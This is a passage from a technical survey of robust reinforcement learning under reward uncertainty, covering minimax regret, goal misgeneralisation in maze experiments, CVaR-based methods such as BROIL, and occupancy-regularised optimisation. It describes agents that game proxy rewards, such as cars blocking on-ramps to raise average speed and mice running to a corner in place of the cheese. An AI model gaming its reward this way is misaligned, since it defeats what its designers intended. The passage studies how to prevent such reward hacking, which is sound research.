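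The agent follows the average by drawing one of the policies at random at the start and keeping to it. Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives a different policy, which can be worse. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells and has two steps. One policy always goes left and the other always goes right. One candidate reward function rewards reaching the left end, and another rewards reaching the right end. If the agent draws a policy at random, it reaches each end with probability 1/2. If it instead tosses a coin at every step, it reaches each end with probability only 1/4.

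A single policy can reproduce the mixture if it weights each policy's actions by how often that policy visits the current state. This is equivalent to averaging the policies' occupancy measures and computing the action probabilities from the average. In the row of cells, only the left-going policy visits the cell to the left of the start, so the combined policy always continues left from there. If the policies are neural networks, the designer can keep a sample of the trained networks or train a new one to imitate the mixture.

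### One network for every prior

Eysenbach and colleagues start from fictitious play, which requires training a policy from scratch in every round. Training only a little per round is faster, but the rewards then change before the agent has learned to deal with them. They therefore give the network the prior as an additional input, so that it can store a different policy for each prior and keep what it has learned about the others when the prior changes.

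The agent trains the network with TD3, which can learn from moves made by earlier policies. The candidates differ only in their rewards, so a stored move remains valid data for all of them, and the agent can rescore it with the current mean reward. In each round, the agent collects new moves, draws a few reward functions from the current prior, averages their scores, and updates the network. The designer then selects the prior that is worst for the current policy. At the end, the agent runs the network with the average of all these priors as its input.

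As printed, this faster algorithm omits the averaging that fictitious play needs to work. In each round, the policy responds only to the latest prior, and the next prior only to the latest policy, as in naive training. Averaging the priors at the end is enough for the bandit, because the cycle visits goals 0 and 20 equally often and the even prior is least favourable. But it fails if going left earns 1 point under the first candidate and going right earns 3 under the second. The cycle again averages to an even prior, for which going right is best, so the agent earns nothing if the first candidate is true. The least favourable prior gives that candidate a probability of 3/4, and the maximin policy goes left three times in four, which guarantees 3/4 of a point. The latest prior also usually puts all the probability on one candidate, so the network gets little training on the mixed prior it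 receives at the end.

The experiments again use the plane with nine zones, but with all eighteen candidate reward functions, so entering a zone may earn or lose points. With the freely moving point, the algorithm quickly found a policy with the highest possible worst-case reward, while naive adversarial training kept cycling. With the car, neither method solved the task. Eysenbach and colleagues expected this because the best worst-case reward can never exceed the best expected reward, but that inequality compares ideal policies and does not explain why training fails. A likelier cause is that the car is hard to steer, which probably hampered the expected-value experiments too.

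They also plotted the prior the algorithm learned for the point. It put most of the probability on penalties in the corner zones and the centre zone, which they describe as a "barricade" that keeps the agent out. This is probably not the only least favourable prior. If the point can go around all nine zones, no policy can guarantee more than this route earns, and the route is already optimal under a uniform prior over the nine penalties. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm avoids cycling on this task, but not that it can find a maximin policy when that policy differs from the one that maximises expected reward.

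This algorithm also returns a best response to the average prior, and that response may not be a maximin policy. If the learned prior gave zero probability to penalties in one of the side zones, a best response might drive through that zone because the expected penalty there would be zero.

### Agents that keep learning

The methods above produce a policy that does not adapt after training. Buening and colleagues look for minimax-regret policies for agents that continue to learn. They mostly treat the reward function as known and the transitions as uncertain, but in one of their tests the agent has to learn the payouts.

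For a finite set of possible processes, one method narrows down the least favourable prior by repeatedly cutting away parts of the space of priors. At each step, it chooses a prior near the centre of the remaining region and finds the Bayes-optimal policy for it. That policy's expected regret is a linear function of the prior, so a flat boundary through the chosen prior separates the priors where the policy's regret is higher than at the chosen prior from those where it is lower. The priors on the lower side cannot be least favourable, because their own Bayes-optimal policies do at least as well as this one. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume.

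The method needs few rounds, but each one requires solving a Bayesian learning problem exactly, which is feasible only for short tasks (the test used five steps). After the method finds the least favourable prior, the agent still has to combine the best responses to it in the right proportions.

For larger problems, the policy and the prior instead change in small steps, the policy to reduce its expected regret and the prior to increase it. With a finite set of processes and a simple form of policy, this is guaranteed to settle near a point where small changes no longer help, though that point may not be the minimax solution. This guarantee does not cover neural networks or infinitely many processes.

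The least favourable priors found in the tests were not generally uniform. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each with an unknown payout probability. Regret was highest when the prior made the arms indistinguishable at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior put slightly more weight on very low and very high payout probabilities than a uniform prior does. With more arms or a longer horizon, its weight shifted towards middling probabilities. So a uniform prior is not necessarily the cautious choice for an agent that learns.

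They then trained agents for 1,000-step tasks with five states and two actions, and evaluated them under six different priors. The policy from the small-step method was the most robust overall. It did better than policies trained for the uniform prior or for the worst prior the method had found.

### When training rarely reveals the wrong goal

Regret can also guide the choice of training situations when the reward function is known. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does nearly as well as one that learns to find the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere after training, the first mouse still runs skilfully to the corner. This failure, in which an agent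 keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

The training reward in this study is correct, because the mouse earns a point only for reaching the cheese. The uncertainty is about which mazes, or levels, the mouse will meet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (reaching the corner) loses more than an amount C under the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages going to the corner.

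Their first theorem concerns maximising average reward over a fixed set of training levels. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average in training, but pursues the proxy goal and loses more than βC afterwards. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 1 per cent, β = 1 and C = 0.9, it is within 0.01 of the best average in training and more than 0.9 below the best average afterwards.

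The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but not that training will find it. An exact optimiser would learn to do well in every level with nonzero probability in training.

By the second theorem, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average value under any distribution of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them, and the minimum is therefore zero. The policy's regret is then at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average under any distribution. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best average value under every distribution has a largest regret of at most ε. If the search for the worst levels misses the true maximum by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

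### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three types of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and each chest is worth a point. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

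They compared domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, with two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. Prioritised level replay stores 4,096 levels and trains the agent on those where it seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

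Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average. As an ideal comparison, the researchers also computed the best possible score exactly from shortest paths.

When distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of training, mice trained with domain randomisation went to the corner instead of the cheese, while those trained with any of the regret-based methods found the cheese. To succeed, domain randomisation needed about 10 per cent of training to be distinguishing levels in this maze and the one with keys, but only about 1 per cent in the one with the dish. The failing mice still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three types of maze at every positive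 share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

The regret-based methods used the same amount of experience as domain randomisation to update the policy, but they also had to try out levels to estimate regret. Training in the cheese mazes took them about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation.

The weaker methods also failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold. A method cannot replay a level it has never drawn, and ACCEL's restricted edits could only make more distinguishing levels from those it already had. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. Some otherwise successful mice also did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

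The worst failure came from estimating regret. In the maze with keys, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The agent rarely achieves a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so its best score so far tends to be lower than the best possible score. The estimated regret is then too low, and ACCEL neglects the levels it should select.

Agents trained with maximin learned nothing useful in any level. Some mazes have walls all around the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them, and an adversary that minimises the agent's score can choose those mazes. The regret-based methods quickly dropped such mazes, because regret is zero when no policy can reach the cheese.

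### From uncertain levels to uncertain rewards

These results do not directly solve the problem of an unknown reward function. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that went there would have no regret, so the search would not favor levels with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, and say that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, like the lava that the engineer forgot.

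The search for high-regret levels can still be used when there are several candidate reward functions. The designer can treat each combination of a maze and a candidate as a separate level. The search would then find mazes where the candidates reward different behaviour, such as going to the corner or going to the cheese, and the designer could say which is right.

The strong guarantee does not carry over, because it relies on the agent seeing which level it is in, as a mouse sees where the cheese is. An agent with an unknown reward function cannot see which candidate is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that see only part of the situation. The shortfall can then exceed ε by as much as the difference between the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve and the lowest expected regret any policy can achieve under the distribution the agent actually meets.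 In the act-or-wait example, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 10/11. If R1 is true, always acting would have given the agent no regret, but the criterion gives it no incentive to get below 10/11.

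## Risk measures between the average and the worst case

Worst-case policies treat a candidate reward function the same whether its probability is one in a million or one half. If the posterior is a bell curve over rewards, every reward function is possible, so every policy's worst case is infinitely bad and maximin cannot rank them. Maximizing the average does use the probabilities, but it lets many good outcomes outweigh a rare disaster. Risk measures between these two keep the probabilities but give extra weight to the candidates under which a policy does badly.

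### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the environment

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses two experiments to separate two reasons a policy's results can vary. In the first, the agent runs a policy many times in a single known process, and its total reward varies by chance. In the second, the agent draws several processes from the posterior and computes the policy's average total reward in each. These averages vary because the agent does not know which process is the true one.

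Suppose action A gains or loses 10 points on a coin toss, whichever reward function is true. Action B always gains 10 under one candidate reward function and always loses 10 under another, and the two candidates are equally likely. Taken once, either action has an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points. But after a thousand runs, A has roughly broken even, while B has gained or lost 10,000 points.

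V(π, R) averages over chance, so A has a value of 0 under both candidates, and only B is risky in the sense used here. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) takes the same approach to uncertain costs and transitions. Other methods measure the risk in the total reward of a single run, so they penalise A as much as B. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes one such method, which guards against both kinds of uncertainty through a game between the agent and an adversary.

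### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the highest value that a policy reaches with a given probability:

maximise y over π and y, subject to Pr( V(π, R) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 5 per cent, the policy gets at least y with 95 per cent probability. In finance, this y is called the "value at risk". As ε shrinks to zero, the criterion becomes maximin.

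The percentile criterion does not account for how bad the excluded cases are. In the 21-armed bandit with eleven equally likely goals (0 and 11 to 20), arm 14 is Bayes-optimal and arm 10 is maximin. With ε = 10 per cent, the agent may ignore one goal. It ignores goal 0 and chooses arm 15 or 16 with equal probability, which guarantees an expected reward of at least −20.5 for each of the other ten goals. If the goal is 0, its expected reward is −240.5, compared with −196 for arm 14. The percentile criterion is meant to be cautious, but its worst case here is worse than that of maximizing the average reward.

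It is also hard to compute. According to the survey, Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, even if only the rewards are uncertain. The exception is a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over rewards. V(π, R) is then Gaussian too, because it is linear in the rewards. If it has mean m and standard deviation s, then for ε = 5 per cent the agent maximises m − 1.64s, which standard solvers do efficiently.

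### Averaging over the tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a policy's average value over the worst fraction t of the probability, called the tail. With t = 1 it is the ordinary average, and with a small enough t it is the value under the worst candidate. Many papers state the level as α = 1 − t, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent, but others use α for t.

In the bandit, the tail can consist of the worst one, two or more of the eleven goals for each arm:

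| Goals in the tail | Best arm | Average over the tail | Worst reward | Average over all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10 | −100 | −100 | −44.1 |
| 3 | 13 | −84.7 | −169 | −28.5 |
| 4 | 14 | −68.3 | −196 | −27.4 |
| 11 | 14 | −27.4 | −196 | −27.4 |

For a fixed set of goals, the best arm is the one closest to their mean. The two worst goals for arm 10 are 0 and 20, whose mean is 10. Adding goal 19 moves the mean to 13, and then adding goal 18 moves it to 14.25, which makes arm 14 the best. Arm 14 is also the best for larger tails. Choosing arm 13 instead of arm 14 lowers the overall average reward by only 1.2 points and raises the worst reward by 27.

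CVaR is also the result of a game against an opponent with limited power:

CVaR = min over q of V(π, q), subject to q(R) ≤ p(R)/t for every R

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this form for the rewards of single runs. When the form is applied to candidate reward functions, an opponent can replace the agent's prior p with a worse prior q. If t is 5 per cent, the opponent can make any candidate up to 20 times as probable, but cannot make an impossible one possible. Maximin removes this limit.

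In the act-or-wait example with a gain g and a loss l, the Bayes-optimal agent acts when the probability of R2 is below g/(g + l). An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst fraction t of outcomes acts only when that probability is below t g/(g + l). With a gain of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a t of 5 per cent, these thresholds are about 1 in 100 and 1 in 2,000.

If V(π, R) is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, its CVaR for a 5 per cent tail is m − 2.06s. Penalising uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of s from m, as is common, is then the same as using CVaR. The two can differ a lot if the distribution is lopsided, for example if a disaster is rare but severe.

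### Bayesian robust optimisation

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, solves

maximise over π: λ E[ V(π, R) ] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ V(π, R) ]

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the result is the Bayes-optimal policy, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts.

Which candidates belong to the tail depends on the policy, which seems to make the problem awkward. BROIL avoids this with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

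CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/t) Σ pᵢ max[ 0, σ − V(π, Rᵢ) ] }

The best σ is the highest reward in the tail. For arm 13 and a tail of three goals, the three worst rewards are −169, −49 and −36. Setting σ = −36 gives shortfalls of 133, 13 and 0. Their average is 48.7, and −36 − 48.7 = −84.7, as in the table.

Replacing each shortfall with an unknown zᵢ gives a linear program:

maximise λ Σ pᵢ Vᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/t) Σ pᵢ zᵢ ] over μ, σ and z, subject to

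zᵢ ≥ σ − Vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every candidate Rᵢ

where Vᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), and the usual flow equations apply to μ. The version in the paper's appendix adds the penalty on z instead of subtracting it, which would let the objective grow without limit.

On a laptop, the program took about two minutes to solve a 60-by-60 grid. Brown and colleagues compare this with two hours for a CVaR method that handled random outcomes under a known reward on a grid of similar size. Reward uncertainty is easier to handle because V is linear in μ.

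BROIL has two versions. The robust version uses V(π, R). The baseline-regret version subtracts from this the demonstrator's value under the same reward function, so a candidate counts as bad when the agent does much worse under it than the demonstrator. The subtraction also removes any constant that makes one candidate look worse than the others.

### Experiments with machines and ambiguous demonstrations

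In the first experiment, an agent manages an ageing factory machine with four states. In each state, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but can be very expensive, especially when the machine is old. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used a tail of 1 per cent.

The Bayes-optimal policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, the agent sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ improved CVaR substantially and reduced expected reward only slightly.

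In the second experiment, the agent watched one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator avoided red and went to the exit, but the demonstration did not show how bad red was or what to do in the top right corner. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and used a 5 per cent tail. The Bayes-optimal policy took a shortcut through red cells. With λ = 0, the baseline-regret version avoided red entirely, because the demonstrator had never entered a red cell. The robust version crossed one red cell, since white cells might also carry a penalty and a long detour would cross many of them.

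Both versions had better tails than two earlier methods. One was a maximin method based on Syed and Schapire's, but Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. The candidate set then contained the negative of every reward function in it, so the agent could not guarantee any improvement over the demonstrator and could only try to match the demonstrator's feature totals. The resulting policy was highly random and sometimes took a long time to reach the exit.

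The comparison also scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so BROIL was bound to do well. The results show how the criteria change behaviour, but they do not show that BROIL would do better under a real person's reward function.

### A version for neural networks

The linear program needs a list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every candidate and finds which candidates are in the tail. It then adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they do well under a weighted sum of the candidates. The weights are

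pᵢ [ λ + (1 − λ)/t ] for candidates in the tail, and pᵢ λ for the rest

With λ = 0.8 and a 5 per cent tail, a candidate in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring takes extra computation but no extra runs in the environment.

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with known priors on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, steering a point across a plane, and reaching for a target with a robot arm. In the steering task, entering a grey region earned 5 points on average but carried a 5 per cent chance of a 500-point penalty. An agent with a high λ went straight through, and one with a low λ almost always went around. Lowering λ had similar effects in the other tasks.

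In all three tasks, however, the tail was no larger than the probability of the worst candidate, so CVaR equalled the worst case. The steering task, for example, used a 4 per cent tail. These experiments therefore tested mixtures of the average and maximin, not CVaR at intermediate tail sizes.

They then inferred rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey region. In another, an arm had to reach a target, sometimes with a region in the way that no demonstration had entered. The table compares average results per episode:

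| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey region | Steps at target | Steps in unfamiliar region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The arm's task resembles the lava problem from inverse reward design. The weight on the unfamiliar region varied from −1 to +1 across the posterior but was positive on average, so the agent that maximised the mean reward often entered it.

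Risk aversion worked in the rubbish task for a less general reason. The mean reward function gave about as much reward for staying out of the grey region as for collecting rubbish, so an agent could do well under it while collecting little. Some candidate reward functions penalised this idling, and guarding against them happened to produce the behaviour the designers wanted.

In the video game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 points, and no other method scored more than 1.7. For this game and the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best of several values of λ. A designer who didn't know the true reward could not have identified that value. In another comparison in their appendix, the rubbish robot spent 2.0 steps in the grey region instead of 0.1.

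Training became unstable when λ was close to zero. In the steering task, the policy for λ = 0 had both a lower average and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2, although an exact solution for λ = 0 would have the highest possible CVaR. A likely cause is that a candidate's weight jumps whenever it enters or leaves the tail. Javed and colleagues got similar results with entropic risk, a smooth alternative that weights each candidate in proportion to pᵢ exp(−κVᵢ). A larger κ puts more weight on the worst candidates, much as multiplicative weights do.

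### Newer penalties for uncertainty

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over rewards and transitions that the agent updates as it learns. It applies CVaR at each step of the value calculation, so different candidates can form the tail at different steps. Like stepwise planning for regret, this can be much too cautious. If an agent goes left once and right once in the left-or-right example, with equally likely candidates and a 50 per cent tail, BROIL's CVaR is 1 but the stepwise calculation gives 0.

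Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's long-run value, with mean m and standard deviation s₁. Three simulated people also score the action, and their scores have standard deviation s₂. The agent usually picks the action with the highest

m / [ 1 + c (s₁ + s₂)/2 ]

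where c sets the strength of the penalty and is normally 2. Singha prefers division because subtracting a large uncertainty can turn a positive value negative and make learning unstable.

Under this rule, an action with a positive mean keeps a positive score however uncertain it is, so it always scores higher than an alternative worth exactly zero. The rule is therefore neither a form of CVaR nor a worst-case criterion. Suppose waiting is worth zero, and acting gains 10 points with a probability of 99.5 per cent and otherwise loses 1,000. The mean of acting is 4.95, so an agent following this rule acts. The CVaR for a 5 per cent tail is −91, so an agent that maximises CVaR waits.

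If the mean is negative, uncertainty raises the score. With c = 2, an action whose value is known to be −2 scores −2, while one with the same mean and s₁ + s₂ = 3 scores −0.5. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive mean. The convergence proof also covers a different rule, which discounts only the immediate reward, by a fixed amount.

The main experiments used grids with traps that gave the agent a deceptive reward of 4, while the real goal was worth 10. On a 6-by-6 grid, an ordinary learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode, and Singha's agent almost never did. On a 10-by-10 grid, Singha's agent made 274 visits over 100 episodes, 93.6 per cent fewer than a standard deep-learning agent, but another table in the paper lists only 10 visits for the same grid and number of episodes.

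The agent avoided the trap but apparently never reached the goal. Its true return on the small grid was −4.0, which is what 40 steps at −0.1 each would give. The feedback made traps easier to spot, because one of the three simulated people gave scores that were five times as noisy around traps as elsewhere. Without any human scores, the agent still reduced trap visits from 16 to 4. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but by its own definition the gap between 9.1 and −4.0 is 13.1.

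Developers of language models use related penalties when several reward models disagree about an answer.

### Choosing the risk level

Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should be much more cautious, but the comparison does not tell a designer which numbers to use. Javed and colleagues found that only tails smaller than 20 per cent made a noticeable difference. Caution also may not increase smoothly. In the bandit, any tail of four or more goals leads to the same arm as the average.

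A designer can work backwards from a concrete choice to the size of the tail. Someone who would risk a loss of 1,000 for a gain of 10 only if the chance of the loss were below 1 in 2,000 is using a tail of about 5 per cent. The designer can also solve the problem for several values of λ and compare the averages and CVaRs of the resulting policies. This requires only the posterior, not the true reward function, and may reveal a policy with a much better CVaR and only a slightly lower average.

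Keeping λ above zero also avoids a flaw in pure CVaR, which depends only on the tail. If two policies do equally well in the tail and one is better everywhere else, pure CVaR gives them the same score.

The right risk level also depends on how the designer scales the candidate reward functions, because multiplying one of them by a large number can make it dominate the tail, even in the baseline-regret version.

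### How many samples the tail needs

An agent that estimates CVaR from posterior samples relies on the small share of them in the tail. With 2,000 samples, BROIL had 20 in the tail in the machine experiment and 100 in the grid experiment. For the rubbish task, PG-BROIL kept 20 samples and used a 5 per cent tail, so the tail contained a single reward function.

A set of 20 independent samples has a 36 per cent chance of missing a candidate whose probability is 5 per cent, and a set of 2,000 has a 14 per cent chance of missing one whose probability is 0.1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of drawing a candidate of probability q at least once requires about 3/q independent samples, or 3,000 when q is 0.1 per cent. The random walks that usually produce the samples require more, because successive samples are similar.

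Optimisation makes the error worse because the agent chooses the policy whose tail looks best on its samples, so the estimated CVaR tends to be too high. A designer can check the policy on fresh samples, though these may also miss rare candidates.

Chen and Bowling's 2012 criterion, described in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy's score as its average performance over the k of N sampled candidates under which it does worst. With k = N this is the ordinary average, and with k = 1 and a large N it approaches maximin. If only the rewards are uncertain, repeated play approximates the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

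### When the posterior is overconfident

More samples do not help if the posterior is wrong. A CVaR agent with a 5 per cent tail is protected against a posterior that understates the probability of some candidate reward functions by a factor of up to 20, because the opponent in the game can raise their probabilities by that much. Inference from behaviour can easily produce larger errors.

Suppose tidying a desk gains 10 points under R1 and loses 10 under R2, the two are equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees its owner tidy once. If the agent assumes a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 1, its probability for R2 falls to 0.0045 per cent. If the owner is actually more careless, with β = 0.1, the correct probability is 27 per cent. With a 5 per cent tail, the agent tidies when its probability for R2 is below 2.5 per cent, so it tidies on the overconfident posterior but would have waited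 with the correct one. The opponent can raise the 0.0045 per cent only to 0.09 per cent.

The choice of β also affected BROIL's grid experiment. With β = 10, the robust policy departed from the demonstration in one state, because the posterior allowed for the demonstrator making occasional mistakes. With a much larger β, it copied every demonstrated action. A designer who is unsure of β can also put a prior on it, which keeps more of the unfavourable candidates in the posterior. In the desk example, giving β = 1 and β = 0.1 equal prior probability leaves R2 at about 13 per cent probability, and the agent waits.

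## Robust optimisation around a trusted reference policy

BROIL and the other methods based on risk measures need a posterior over reward functions. Many designers have only a proxy reward function and a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, but these are enough to define a set of candidate reward functions. If the proxy tracks the true reward fairly well in the situations that arise under the reference policy, the true reward function is in the set of all functions that track the proxy equally well there. The agent can then look for the policy with the best worst case over this set.

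### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true aim is to shorten commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy, because among ordinary drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

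They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by occupancy measure (normalised in this section to sum to 1). The proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount on pairs that the reference policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

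To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

If a policy visits only situations that take up a fraction f of the reference policy's time, and visits them in the same relative proportions, its χ² divergence from the reference policy is 1/f − 1. For example, the divergence is 5 when f = 1/6.

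Let g be the proxy gain, meaning the policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in the corresponding units, is at least

(1/r) [ g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Computing the ratio μ/μ_ref directly is infeasible in a large environment, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio.

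Language model developers usually penalise differences between action probabilities instead. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by that measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

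The reference policy's true return on this task was −72,600, and training on the proxy alone gave −599,000. The best penalty on action probabilities gave about −73,000 to −75,000, while ORPO reached −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. ORPO also beat the reference policy in the other four environments tested. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer could not observe.

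### Deriving the worst case

ORPO maximises a lower bound on the worst-case reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive an exact formula for the worst-case reward and train a policy to maximise it.

Let X be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let E_ref be an average over the reference policy's state-action pairs. The candidate set contains every reward function R with

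E_ref[R] = 0, E_ref[R²] = 1 and E_ref[R X] = r

The first two conditions put all the candidates on one scale. Since the reference policy has a value of 0 under every candidate, the maximin policy has the largest guaranteed improvement over it. Choosing another common mean or standard deviation would not change which policy is best.

The agent's value is an average over its own state-action pairs, while the conditions are averages over the reference policy's. A change of measure removes this mismatch. With L = μ/μ_ref,

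Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a) = Σ μ_ref(s, a) L(s, a) R(s, a) = E_ref[L R]

The same step gives E_ref[L] = 1, E_ref[L X] = g and E_ref[L²] = 1 + χ².

To find the R that minimises E_ref[L R], we attach a multiplier to each condition and form the Lagrangian:

E_ref[ L R − λ₁ X R − λ₂ R − λ₃ R² ] + λ₁ r + λ₃

Setting its derivative with respect to each R(s, a) to zero gives

R* = (L − λ₁ X − λ₂) / (2λ₃)

The three conditions then determine the multipliers. The mean condition gives λ₂ = 1, the correlation condition gives λ₁ = g − 2rλ₃, and the variance condition gives λ₃ = −½ √((χ² − g²)/(1 − r²)). The root is negative because we want a minimum. Substituting these values gives the adversarial reward:

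R* = r X − √(1 − r²) (L − 1 − g X) / √(χ² − g²)

The worst reward function thus keeps a fraction r of the proxy and subtracts a penalty wherever the policy goes more often than the proxy alone would explain. Averaging R* over the policy's own state-action pairs gives the objective:

maximise over π: r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ensures that χ² is never smaller than g².

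R* is the worst case even though the variance condition makes the candidate set non-convex, which means that a point with zero derivative need not be a global minimum. The mean and correlation conditions fix two coordinates of R, and the variance condition confines the rest to a sphere, where the only stationary points of a linear function are its maximum and its minimum.

### What the guarantee is worth

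Take r = 0.4 and a proxy gain of g = 1. If χ² = 5, the guaranteed change in true reward is

0.4 − √0.84 × √(5 − 1) = −1.43

If χ² = 1.1, the guarantee is 0.4 − √0.84 × √0.1 ≈ +0.11. Two policies with the same proxy score can therefore have very different guarantees.

Suppose the proxy is +1 during half of the reference policy's time and −1 during the other half. Policy A spends all its time in the good half, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Policy B spends all its time in a third of the good half. Both have a proxy gain of 1, but A's divergence is 1 and B's is 5.

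| Share of the reference policy's time | Proxy | Share of A's time | Share of B's time | Worst reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | +1 | 1/3 | 1 | −1.43 |
| 1/3 | +1 | 2/3 | 0 | +1.32 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

The reward function in the last column has mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy. Like the proxy, it is higher on average in the good half, but it is lowest exactly where B spends its time. Policy A is guaranteed a gain of 0.4, because its average reward depends only on the average over the good half. If A left out one twenty-first of the good half, its divergence would be 1.1 and its guarantee would fall to 0.11.

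The guarantee is positive when χ² is below g²/(1 − r²), which is 1.19 in this example. With r = 0.9 the limit rises to 5.26, and even B has a positive guarantee of 0.03.

ORPO's bound is −2.62 for a divergence of 5 and +0.10 for a divergence of 1.1. It is less precise, but it is positive under exactly the same condition, so the two methods certify the same policies as improvements, though they can choose different policies from that set.

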